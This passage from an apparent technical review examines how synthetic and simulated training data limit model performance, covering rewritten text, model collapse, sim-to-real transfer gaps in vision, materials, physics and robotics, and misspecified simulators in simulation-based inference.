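Here N is the size of the model, N_r is the size of the rewriter, D is the number of training tokens, and R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites. When the two models are the same size, a rewritten token takes two-thirds more compute than an original one. At the largest compute budget, a model trained on the mixture with 71% rewrites therefore sees about 82 billion tokens instead of 120 billion, and it processes each original token about five times instead of 24.

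Five passes is close to the four that Muennighoff and colleagues found almost as good as fresh text, so much of the benefit may come from replacing excessive repetition with varied wording. That would also fit Min's finding that less exact repetition did less harm. For the 3-billion-parameter model, rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question answering the original text alone was best at budgets up to six epochs.

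In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues had more original text than they could use, and they used an outside model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce rewrites. For general text, the estimated best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². A model with 22 billion parameters trained on that mixture reached a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 with original text alone. A 2026 paper by Qin and co-workers had projected that paraphrases would stop helping above seven billion parameters.

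The rewriter's performance was not an upper limit either. The 22-billion-parameter model beat it on 10 of 16 text collections with about a tenth of the training computation, though the rewriter was still slightly ahead on average, at 0.972. On code, training on rewrites alone cut the loss from 1.04 to 0.53. The rewriter had trained on high-quality code that was scarce in the web text, so part of that gain probably came from knowledge outside the web text.

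### A plateau estimated from far below it

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, report that gains from synthetic mathematics problems level off near 300 billion tokens. They extracted concepts from about 520,000 web documents, had one large model combine them into new questions and another write the answers, then trained smaller models on the results. They fitted the error rate on a standard mathematics test to

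error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

where D_l represents what the model already knew. The largest dataset they actually used had 4.5 billion tokens, so the reported plateau is an extrapolation by a factor of 67.

| Parameters | Measured, 4.5 billion tokens | Predicted, 300 billion | Predicted, 1 trillion | Predicted, 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

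The fit predicts that the smaller model will overtake the larger one by the time training reaches a trillion tokens. That is hard to believe when both train on the same data, and it suggests that the measurements are not enough to estimate the final accuracy well.

Qin and colleagues tested levelling off more directly in a smaller experiment, generating up to 300,000 questions from only 2,000 documents. Accuracy soon stopped improving when they made new questions by rephrasing existing ones, but it was still rising at 300,000 questions when they recombined concepts from the documents. How soon accuracy stops improving therefore depends on how the generator uses its source material as well as on how much material it has. Their models also gained knowledge from outside the documents, because the large models that wrote the questions and answers had themselves been trained extensively.

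### Rare cases that a generator leaves out

Language models tend to produce rare material less often than it occurs in their training data, partly because common sampling methods discard unlikely words. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, worked out what this does to a mixture of real and synthetic data. Suppose the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), and the generator produces only the k most common facts. If a fraction π of the training data is real, learning slows down and speeds up again at about

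k^β and k^β/π examples

The model first learns common facts, which appear in both the real and the generated data. It then improves slowly, because rare facts appear only in the real data, until it has seen enough real examples to learn them. If none of the data is real, this slow stretch never ends. With k = 70, β = 2 and 6.25% real data, it runs from 4,900 to 78,400 examples.

An image experiment with those values showed the predicted pattern. But the "synthetic" pictures were real photographs with added distortions, and the researchers removed the rare classes from them by hand. The experiment therefore supports the calculation but doesn't measure how much a real generator leaves out.

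### Training generators on their own output

Errors can build up if each new generator learns from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects. This gradual decline is called model collapse.

Model collapse occurs even when the generator is just a bell curve. If you fit the curve to n numbers by maximum likelihood, draw n new numbers from it, and repeat, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the spread shrinks towards zero on a timescale of roughly n rounds. For a model that reproduces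 word frequencies, they found that the time until it loses a word is about proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, and it cannot come back.

Drawing unlimited samples in every round would prevent this shrinkage, because each fit would recover the previous curve exactly. The error from the first, finite set of real data would remain. Real networks also introduce modelling errors in each round, such as losing rare material, and more samples do not fix these.

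*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replies that collapse depends on throwing the real data away. When each new model trained on the real data together with all the synthetic data so far, it did not occur. Estimating a mean shows why. Let s be the variance of a single number and n the number added per round, and suppose only the mean is unknown. If each round replaces the old data, the errors add up, and after t rounds the expected squared error is

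t · s/n

If each round adds to the old data instead, the new numbers have less and less influence on the average, and the expected squared error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · s/n

In linear regression, if each round's synthetic data replace the earlier data, the test error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of a model fitted to the original real sample. If the synthetic data are added to the earlier data instead, the error is 1.63 times as large by then and approaches a limit of about 1.64 times.

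The accumulated synthetic data still made the estimate worse than one from the real sample alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the same drawback, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating too much synthetic data made the final model perform worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding new real data in every round as another remedy. Unlike more samples from the generator, new real data can supply information that the original dataset lacked. Because language models increasingly write the text on the web, Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 as their original text, to reduce the amount of model-written text.

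## Tests of simulation-trained networks on real measurements

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on new data from the simulator that produced their training data. On real data, a network's error also reflects the simulator's inaccuracies. To distinguish this effect from a shortage of examples, researchers train on increasing amounts of simulated data and check whether the error on real data levels off above zero.

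### Rendered pictures and real photographs

Mikami and colleagues trained ResNets on computer-rendered pictures of objects in a room. They then fine-tuned the networks, which means continuing the training on a small set of real photographs, and measured the error on other photographs. The results followed a transfer law:

error on real data ≈ D · n^(−α) + C

Here n is the number of rendered pictures, D and α describe how quickly performance improves as n grows, and C is the transfer gap. The law fitted most pairings of four rendered tasks with three real ones, and in a further test it still held at 1.28 million pictures.

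The gap also depends on s, the number of real photographs used for fine-tuning. Mikami and colleagues' full formula is

error = δ · (γ + n^(−α)) · s^(−β)

The fit gave α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8 for networks that learned to list the objects in rendered pictures and then to classify ImageNet photographs. The errors below follow from those values.

| Rendered pictures | 25,600 real photographs | 819,200 real photographs |
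|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.8% | 26.1% |
| 64,000 | 76.4% | 25.0% |
| Unlimited | 76.1% | 24.9% |

By this fit, 18,000 rendered pictures are enough to bring the error within 1% of its floor, regardless of the number of photographs. Doubling the number of photographs lowers that floor by a fifth. Part of the transfer gap therefore comes from the shortage of real photographs, so the gap is not a fixed property of the renderer.

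These runs reused training samples instead of drawing fresh ones. For object detection, every network processed 14.4 million pictures, so a network trained on 64,000 distinct pictures processed each one 225 times. The program also took ten pictures of every scene from different camera positions. The falling part of the curve therefore reflects the benefits of both less repetition and more scenes.

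Mikami and colleagues then changed the renderer. The gap shrank when they placed up to ten objects in a picture instead of one, when they varied the lights, and when they varied the textures of the floor and walls. Greater variety also made the error fall more slowly as they added pictures, so a varied simulator can give worse results than a uniform one when there are few pictures and better results when there are many.

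Adding textures to the objects widened the gap, even though the textured set had 173 objects and the plain set only 58. Mikami and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to recognise objects by their textures, an easy clue that helped little on real photographs. The gap C fell roughly as a power of network size from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, so extra capacity did not make the networks more specialised to the simulator in these experiments.

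### When another simulation stops paying

Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, tested the same law on polymers. They simulated the motion of the atoms in about 70,000 polymers, trained networks to predict a polymer's properties from its chemical structure, and fine-tuned them on laboratory measurements. For density, they fitted

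error = (0.0192 + 0.338 · n^(−0.265)) · m^(−0.239) + 0.0535

where n is the number of simulated polymers and m the number of measured ones. They also calculated how many extra simulations would lower the error as much as one extra measurement. With their full database, the answer was 221. The other rows in the table apply the same calculation to databases of other sizes, always with 601 measured polymers.

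| Simulated polymers | Error | Simulations worth one measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0694 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0640 | 25 |
| 71,068 | 0.0615 | 221 |
| 1 million | 0.0595 | 4,800 |
| Unlimited | 0.0577 | – |

Starting from the full database, 71,068 further simulations would reduce the error by 1%, and 601 further measurements would reduce it by 2%. If measuring one polymer costs as much as simulating 1,000, simulation is the better purchase until the database reaches about 260,000 polymers. Beyond that size, more simulations would still lower the error, but measurements would do so for less money.

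The error that would remain with unlimited simulations and measurements is uncertain. The formula puts it at 0.0535, but when Minami and colleagues fitted the density curve against the number of simulations alone, the curve fell towards zero. It was similarly difficult to locate a floor far beyond the data by fitting jet-tagging losses.

More simulation may not be worthwhile even when the fitted gap is zero. For refractive index, the gap was practically zero, but the exponent was only 0.0145. At that rate, ten times as many simulations would reduce the error by 3.3%, and halving it would take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many.

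More accurate simulations seem to narrow the gap. Simulated densities and refractive indices agree well with measurements, and the error for both kept falling across the whole range of training set sizes. The simulations ignore quantum effects and considerably overestimate heat capacity, and the error for that property fell more slowly beyond about 10,000 polymers. For thermal conductivity, where the simulated values have slight biases and large random fluctuations, the error stopped falling at about the same point. But the properties also differed in how many measurements were available, with 607 for density and only 39 for thermal conductivity. A cleaner test would compare a crude and an accurate simulation of the same property.

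### Exact labels from different generators

Wrong labels cannot explain the failures in Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. They trained transformers to integrate mathematical functions, a task where a computer can check any answer by differentiating it. They produced the training problems in three ways:

- Forward generation draws a random function and asks the algebra program SymPy to integrate it, discarding the functions that SymPy cannot solve.
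- Backward generation draws a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function the answer.
- Integration by parts combines random functions with integrals already in the collection to work out new ones.

Each training set contained 20 or 40 million problems. The table gives the share of test problems for which at least one of the network's 50 best candidate answers was correct.

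| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A network trained only on backward problems solved almost every new backward problem but barely a quarter of the forward ones. It failed to integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Lample and Charton traced this to the length of the expressions. Backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers 21, so the network learns that integrating makes an expression shorter. This is usually wrong for forward problems, which average 19 symbols and have answers averaging 50.

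More backward problems could hardly have helped, since the network already solved 99.7% of them. Lample and Charton also tried larger networks and saw no improvement. Adding forward problems to the training set did help, and the last row shows that one network can handle all three kinds. The low scores therefore came from problems the generators left out, even though all the answers they produced were correct.

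The near-perfect scores within one generator may somewhat overstate the networks' ability. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that the methods produce training and test expressions that are far too similar for the test to be properly independent. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) built harder tests by hand and searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects problems. The algorithm found large collections of failures, although the networks did well on the usual test set. Both criticisms concern the high scores, so they don't cast doubt on the drop in scores between generators.

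A network can still solve problems that the program that labelled its data cannot. The network trained on forward problems, which SymPy labelled, integrated some functions that SymPy cannot, although SymPy scored higher overall on the backward test, with 30% against 17.2%.

### Top-quark taggers and rival simulators

Particle physicists have several simulators that describe the same collisions differently. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) uses them to estimate how much six top-quark taggers depend on details that a simulator may have wrong. ATLAS trained the taggers on about nine million simulated jets. The table gives background rejection when a tagger accepts half of the top-quark jets.

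| Tagger | Input | Parameters | Background rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | Jet drawn as an image | 1,499,585 | 18 |
| Energy flow network | Particles, weighted by momentum | 959,251 | 24 |
| Baseline network | 15 summary quantities | 133,381 | 47 |
| Plain dense network | Particles | 876,641 | 73 |
| Particle flow network | Particles | 754,501 | 93 |
| ParticleNet | Particles and their neighbours | 764,887 | 156 |

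ATLAS altered the test jets and reran the trained taggers on them to estimate the effect of errors in the detector simulation. It removed some particle tracks, shifted and blurred the measured energies, and blurred the positions. Separate detector studies had shown how large each error could plausibly be.

ATLAS estimated the uncertainty from errors in the simulated physics by changing the simulator. Quarks and gluons radiate further particles and then turn into particles a detector can record, and no program calculates these steps exactly. For top-quark jets, ATLAS used two programs, Pythia and Herwig, and found the cut-off score that accepts half of the jets from each. It counted the difference in background rejection between the two cut-offs as an uncertainty. For background jets, it changed the models of radiation and particle formation separately, and also varied two arbitrary scales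 in the calculation by factors of two. The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of all these differences.

The taggers with the best rejection had the largest uncertainties, except for ResNet 50, which had large uncertainties and the poorest rejection. The physics models were the largest source of uncertainty at most jet momenta. A tagger that uses finer details of a jet can separate the classes better, but the simulators differ on those details.

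The energy flow network has 25% more parameters than ParticleNet but is much less sensitive to the choice of simulator, because its design gives little weight to low-momentum particles. Capacity alone therefore does not explain this sensitivity. Generating more jets with Pythia would not show which simulator describes low-momentum particles correctly.

These uncertainties are estimated limits on how much a tagger's performance might change on real jets. ATLAS compared them with collision data only for the baseline network, and the real difference stayed within the estimated limit at every momentum tested. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (Greif, 2026), a dissertation that includes the ATLAS study, adds that this tagger recognised real top-quark jets less efficiently than simulated ones throughout. The result does not show how large the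 difference would be for ParticleNet.

### GN2 on real collisions

ATLAS has measured the performance of GN2, a transformer for flavour tagging, on real jets. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* compares GN2 with its predecessor, DL1d. Each GN2 network has about 2.3 million parameters and was trained on about 260 million simulated jets. To guard against memorisation, ATLAS trained four copies, each without a different quarter of the simulated jets, and tags each simulated jet with the copy that did not train on it.

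To measure how simulation errors affect a tagger, ATLAS needs real jets whose origin it can infer without the tagger. For example, when two top quarks decay into an electron, a muon and two jets, the jets almost always come from bottom quarks. ATLAS selected a sample of such events that was about 90% pure and used a statistical fit to account for the rest. It found c-jets in other top-quark events and light jets in collisions that also produced a Z boson.

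With both networks set to accept 70% of b-jets, GN2 rejected c-jets 3.5 times as well as DL1d in real data, and light jets 1.8 times as well. In simulation, the gains were just over 3 for c-jets and 1.6 for light jets. The improvement ATLAS found in simulation therefore carried over to real collisions almost unchanged.

The evidence on the remaining gap is mixed. Greif describes ATLAS results in which better light-jet rejection came with "larger differences in performance between data and simulation", as the top-quark study would suggest. The GN2 paper reports that data and simulation agreed about equally well for GN2 and DL1d. These descriptions can both be correct if Greif means absolute differences and the GN2 paper means relative ones. Suppose one tagger has a rejection of 100 in simulation and 80 in data, and a better one has 300 and 240. The difference grows from 20 to 60, but rejection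 is a fifth lower in data for both taggers.

ATLAS also tested GN2 on jets from simulators it had not trained on. The share of b-jets it accepted changed by less than 2%, the share of light jets by about 4% at most, and the share of c-jets by up to 10%. DL1d's acceptance rates changed by similar amounts, and neither tagger was more stable in every case. A more accurate tagger therefore does not have to depend more on one simulator, although the more accurate top-quark taggers did.

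Physicists use the measurements to correct the number of jets they expect a tagger to accept. This prevents a known mismatch from biasing their results, but the ATLAS Collaboration notes that the correction cannot restore performance lost on real data. The corrections also have uncertainties, which can cancel part of the benefit of a better tagger. ATLAS has to update them as conditions change. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026), it measured GN2's efficiency on collisions recorded at a higher energy in 2022 and 2023.

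The next tagger, GN3, keeps GN2's four transformer layers but also uses neutral particles and more information about each track. Giacalone reports that it improves rejection by a further factor of 1.8 for c-jets and 2.3 for light jets in top-quark events. The simulation has to describe each additional input correctly.

### Robots trained on simulated and real demonstrations

Robotics researchers often include the real data from the start instead of saving it for fine-tuning. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained networks to imitate demonstrations, predicting the right movement from camera images. They minimised a weighted sum of the two losses:

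L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real

In this formula, α is the probability that a training example comes from the simulation. At α = 1, the robot must operate in the real world without training on any real data. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula and sets α slightly below 1 when a few real demonstrations are available.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid robot at a table, on three real tasks each. They collected 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. One of their simulated datasets contained 72,000 demonstrations from 24 kitchen tasks. A program produced 3,000 for each task by cutting up 50 human demonstrations, adapting the pieces to new object positions and joining them.

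Adding simulated data improved performance on the real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene. The choice of α, the share of simulated data in the training mix, was crucial. A value near 1 increases the effect of simulation errors, as in the bound Ben-David and colleagues proved for mixtures, while a low value makes the network depend on a few real demonstrations.

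Unlimited simulation does not remove the second problem, because training still repeats the real demonstrations. With 50 real and 72,000 simulated demonstrations of equal length and α = 0.9, the network processes each real demonstration 160 times as often as each simulated one. It could overfit the 50 real demonstrations even if it never saw a simulated one twice.

The image experiments suggest that real demonstrations should lower the level at which simulated ones stop helping. Robot trials measure this level much less precisely. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares three ways of training a two-armed robot, all with the same 80 real demonstrations:

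| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human and robot demonstrations, no simulation | 45% |
| The same with simulation, all mixed together | 55% |
| Simulation and human demonstrations first, real robot last | 75% |

The standard errors for the first two rows are 11 percentage points, which corresponds to about 20 trials each, so the ten-point gain from mixing in simulation could be due to chance. The order of training may matter more than whether the mixture contains simulation, but the 20-point difference between the last two rows is also less than two standard errors. A plateau in real success rates is hard to detect because reducing the standard error to two points would take about 600 trials per method. Networks trained on rendered images can be tested on thousands of real photographs, but a person usually has to reset the scene after every robot trial.

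The quality of simulated data can matter more than the quantity. *SimScale* (2026) describes a system that starts from one human demonstration and generates the rest. With ten 3D object models, it outperformed, on average, all the competing simulation methods with 40 models and 120 human demonstrations. The methods differ in several ways, so the result does not isolate what made the data better, but it shows that the number of object models or demonstrations is a poor guide to how useful the data is.

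### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's settings at random, including the lighting, camera position, friction and weight of objects, instead of trying to match reality exactly. A network that works across all these variations may also work in the real world, which is like one more variation. Mikami and colleagues' experiments support this idea, since random lights and backgrounds reduced the transfer gap.

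A short calculation shows why the range of settings matters. Suppose the simulator uses setting k with probability p_k, and the network's error in that setting is e_k. Its average error in training is

ē = Σ p_k · e_k

No error is negative, so the real setting's term, p_real · e_real, cannot exceed the average. Therefore

e_real ≤ ē / p_real

If the real setting accounts for 20% of the simulated examples and the average error is 1%, the error in the real setting is at most 5%. If more simulation drives the average error towards zero, the error in the real setting must also approach zero. But if the simulator never draws the real setting, the average error can reach zero without limiting the real error.

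This calculation assumes that one of the simulator's settings reproduces reality. If the simulator leaves out a physical effect, such as the bending of a soft object, no range of friction or lighting settings will include the real case.

In Lample and Charton's integration experiments, accuracy depended on how well the training data covered the test problems. Adding by-parts problems to backward ones made the training data more varied and raised accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%. Accuracy reached 94.3% only when the training set included forward problems. Training provides a guarantee only within the range it covers, but a network can also do well outside that range when the new cases are similar enough. The network trained on forward problems, for example, scored 88.9% on the by-parts test.

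With very wide ranges, the network trains mostly on settings far from the real one. If a simulator has ten uncertain quantities and a team doubles the range of each, the original region makes up only 1/1,024 of the new one. Maddukuri and colleagues note that finding suitable ranges can take careful tuning and considerable human effort.

Randomisation can also force a compromise that more data does not remove. For example, a robot may have to choose how hard to push a box, where the ideal force equals the friction and the penalty is the squared difference between them. If the simulator draws friction evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 and the robot cannot tell which value applies, the force that minimises its average penalty is 0.5. On a real floor with a friction of 0.3, that force gives a penalty of 0.04 however many simulated pushes the robot trained on, even though 0.3 is well within the simulated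 range. A robot that could estimate the friction from its first push would not have this problem.

As a similar remedy, physicists give a network the uncertain simulator setting as an additional input. Greif describes this as typically the best approach to a mismatch between training and real data, because the network can learn the right answer for each setting instead of one compromise for all settings. The approach requires physicists to know in advance what kinds of mismatch to expect.

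## Statistical inference with a wrong simulator

Scientists often want to work backwards from an observation to the simulator settings that best explain it, for example from a gravitational wave to the masses of the two black holes that collided to produce it. In simulation-based inference, they train a network on simulated pairs of settings and observations. Given a real observation, the network returns a probability distribution over the settings, called the posterior. Running more simulations helps if the posterior is wrong because there were too few, but it may help little or not at all if the simulator itself is wrong.

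### From a distance to a throwing angle

*Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), explains the method with a simulated ball throw. The unknown setting, or parameter, is the throwing angle θ, and the observation x is the distance the ball travels. Every throw has the same force, but the tailwind and the measurement error vary at random, so the same angle can give different distances. The task is to find which angles are plausible for a ball that landed 13 metres away.

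Their method, neural posterior estimation (NPE), has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, the distribution of angles assumed before any measurement. Deistler and colleagues use a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees.
2. Draw 1,000 angles from the prior and simulate one throw for each.
3. Train a network that takes a distance x and outputs a distribution q(θ|x) over angles.
4. Give the trained network the real distance.

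The training loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log q(θᵢ|xᵢ)

which is low when the network gives a high probability to the angle that produced each distance. The network is a normalizing flow, which reshapes a bell curve in steps until it matches a more complicated distribution. Its output can therefore have two peaks, as it does for 13 metres, because a flat throw and a steep one can both travel that far. The same network also handles 15 or 16 metres without further training.

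With unlimited simulations, the loss becomes

L = constant + average over simulated x of KL(p(θ|x) ‖ q(θ|x))

where p(θ|x) is the exact posterior and KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. A flexible enough network that minimises this loss gives the exact posterior for distances the simulator produces. But the average covers only simulated distances. If the simulator never produces a certain distance, the network's answer there has no effect on the loss, however bad it is.

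### Overconfidence from too few simulations

A flexible network trained on few simulations can put nearly all the probability on the one angle paired with each distance in its training set. Aitchison treats this false certainty as the mark of overfitting. Deistler and colleagues recommend early stopping to limit it. Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues refreshed the simulations during training, which also reduces it.

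Researchers detect overconfidence by measuring coverage. A 90% credible region is the smallest set of parameter values that contains 90% of the network's probability. To test it, they draw n new parameters from the prior, simulate an observation for each, and calculate

coverage = (number of regions that contain the true parameter)/n

The result should be 90%. If it is 75%, the network is overconfident and its regions are too small. If it is 97%, the regions are larger than necessary. This is usually less harmful, because a scientist is unlikely to rule out the true value.

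Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage for seven methods on seven problems, including a queue, a predator-prey population and colliding black holes. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For NPE and one other method, they tested each network on at least 5,000 new simulations, enough to measure 90% coverage with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, and the overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations.

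More simulations generally made the posteriors more accurate, but even large simulated training sets did not guarantee adequate coverage. The networks trained for 100 epochs on fixed sets, so the experiment does not show how much overconfidence would have remained with fresh simulations at every step.

The other five methods produce a posterior for only one observation at a time. Some work in rounds, using the current posterior to choose which parameters to simulate next. If an early round wrongly excludes a value, later rounds will rarely simulate it, which can reinforce the mistake. These methods also take a lot of computation to check, because each test observation requires a new run. Hermans and colleagues had enough computing time for only 300 observations per test, and evaluating one such method still took about 2,800 processor-days, compared with 200 for a method like NPE.

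A posterior can have good coverage without being informative. For example, a network that returns the prior for every observation has perfect coverage. Calibration tests also do not rank methods by accuracy. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) applied several methods to a simulated falling feather. A calibration test rejected the NPE posterior but not the posterior from another method, even though NPE was closer to the exact posterior on average.

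### Remedies for overconfidence

The simplest remedy in Delaunoy's thesis is to train several networks and average their posteriors. If one network puts the angle between 20 and 25 degrees and another between 30 and 35, the average covers both ranges. In the experiments by Hermans and colleagues, averaging five networks gave higher coverage than a single network on average, though some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations worked less reliably, possibly because each network had fewer distinct examples.

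Delaunoy and co-workers also developed a technique called balancing, first for neural ratio estimation (NRE). In NRE, a classifier estimates the probability d that a parameter and an observation belong together, as opposed to being a random pairing. Multiplying the prior by d/(1 − d) gives the posterior. Balancing adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the classifier towards

average d on true pairs + average d on random pairs = 1

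A classifier that meets this condition tends to be less confident than the ideal one. The ideal classifier meets it too, so the penalty does not rule out the exact answer when simulations are plentiful. However, the lower confidence holds only on average, so a particular posterior can still be too narrow. Too strong a penalty makes the posterior uninformative. In one test with 1,024 simulations, the posterior reverted to the prior when the penalty weight exceeded about 1,000. Delaunoy suggests a default weight of 100. Later work extended balancing to NPE.

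One can also correct the regions after training. If a network's 95% regions contain the true parameter only 90% of the time but its 98% regions contain it 95% of the time, one can report the 98% regions as 95% regions. For simulators too slow to run often, Delaunoy proposes Bayesian neural networks, which treat the weights as uncertain, and reports that they reduce overconfidence even with few simulations.

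### An observation the simulator does not produce

The coverage tests and these remedies assume the simulator is correct. In the ball-throwing example, the simulator includes only weak tailwinds. If a strong gust carries a real ball farther than any simulated one, the simulator is misspecified for that observation. A throw that lands behind the thrower causes the same problem, because the prior excludes negative angles.

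The network has to extrapolate to the long throw, and the resulting posterior can be narrow and far from the true angle. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network may neither treat the throw like the longest simulated one nor return a very wide distribution.

Running the simulator more often does not solve this. If an observation has almost no probability under the simulator, few simulations will resemble it "no matter how large the simulation budget" (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026, *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*).

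*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) uses a simple test problem. The simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1. The network has to infer θ from the sample mean and the sample standard deviation. The "real" data also contain noise, with standard deviation σ, that the simulator leaves out.

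| Extra noise σ | Typical standard deviation of the data | Chance of a simulated value at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | About 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | About 1 in 70 million |
| 2 | 2.24 | About 1 in 10⁵³ |

The highest standard deviation is typically about 1.24 among 1,000 simulations and about 1.32 among 100,000. Even the higher figure is below the typical value for the mildest extra noise.

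Coverage tests cannot reveal the problem. Given the same numbers, a test with 5,000 new simulations would almost certainly include nothing like the noisy data, so the network could pass perfectly and still fail on the one observation the scientist cares about.

### Varying the budget and the error together

Cannon and colleagues trained networks for this problem on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, then tested them on 50 observations at each level of σ from 0 to 4. They knew the exact posterior that follows from the simulator's assumptions, so they could measure how much of its probability fell inside each network's credible regions. This separates the network's error from the error in the simulator's assumptions.

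Besides NPE and NRE, they tested neural likelihood estimation, which learns how probable each observation is for a given parameter. The table shows how many of the five noise levels gave results that they labelled unusable.

| Simulations | NPE | Neural likelihood estimation | NRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More simulations clearly helped, even though they hardly extended the range of simulated data. The exact posterior depends only on the sample mean, so the network has to learn to ignore the standard deviation. It probably learns this more accurately from a larger training set, which would also make it extrapolate better. Even with 100,000 simulations, though, the posteriors generally became less conservative as the noise increased, and differed more between networks trained from different random starting points.

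In a second, harder problem, the simulator generated financial returns, and Cannon and colleagues imitated a market shock by multiplying 16 of every 100 values by a factor of 5 to 20. Even with 100,000 simulations, no method was satisfactory at every level of shock. Changing the number of layers or hidden units made no qualitative difference in their experiments, so excess capacity does not seem to be the main cause.

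Ensembles reduced the errors in some cases, as did a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, but neither prevented failure everywhere. Rejection sampling, an older method that doesn't use a neural network, was more robust on the bell-curve problem. It ran 100,000 simulations and kept the parameters of the 1,000 whose output was closest to the observation. Its credible regions were large enough at every noise level. On the market problem, the regions covered too little of the exact posterior, which Cannon and colleagues think is probably due to bias.

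Other studies found that the errors grow with the mismatch. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compares NPE with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that uses the simulator's probabilities directly. The two methods gave nearly identical posteriors when the simulator was right and considerably different ones when it was wrong. Both relied on the same simulator, so its wrong assumptions alone cannot explain the difference.

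*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, in a test with only 100 simulations, a wrong prior harmed the results more than a wrong model of the measurements did. The test compared each posterior with the one from the correct model, so even an exact calculation with the wrong prior would have scored badly.

### When the calculation is exact

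In the bell-curve problem, even a perfect network would give misleading answers. The simulator assumes a standard deviation σ of 1, so with 100 numbers the exact posterior for the mean θ has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the real σ is 2, the sample mean typically misses θ by about 0.22, and the posterior's 95% credible region contains θ only about 62% of the time. This shortfall in coverage is the counterpart of the transfer gap for credible regions, and more simulations cannot reduce it.

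MCMC has an advantage when the simulator is wrong. Chatha and colleagues note that, with enough data, it settles on the parameters that bring the simulator as close as possible to the real process, and they know of no such guarantee for the neural methods.

Scientists can sometimes avoid extrapolation by giving the network only summaries that the simulator reproduces well. In the bell-curve problem, they could leave out the standard deviation and keep the sample mean, which is well within the simulated range even for the noisy data. The network could then return the simulator's exact posterior. But that posterior would still be too narrow, and the scientists would have discarded the number that showed the simulator was wrong.

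### Checking the observation itself

To find out whether a network has to extrapolate, one has to compare the real observation with the simulations. Deistler and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- A prior predictive check plots the simulated data and looks at whether the observation falls within their range. It takes little effort but can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.
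- A density check trains a second network to estimate how probable each observation is under the simulator. A real observation with a far lower value than the simulated ones is a warning.
- A posterior predictive check runs the simulator with parameters drawn from the posterior and compares the results with the observation. A poor match can mean that the simulator is wrong or that the network had too few simulations.

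Chatha and colleagues turn the density check into a statistical test. Their p-value is the share of simulated datasets that are less probable than the real one by the network's estimate. They reject the simulator if the p-value is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%.

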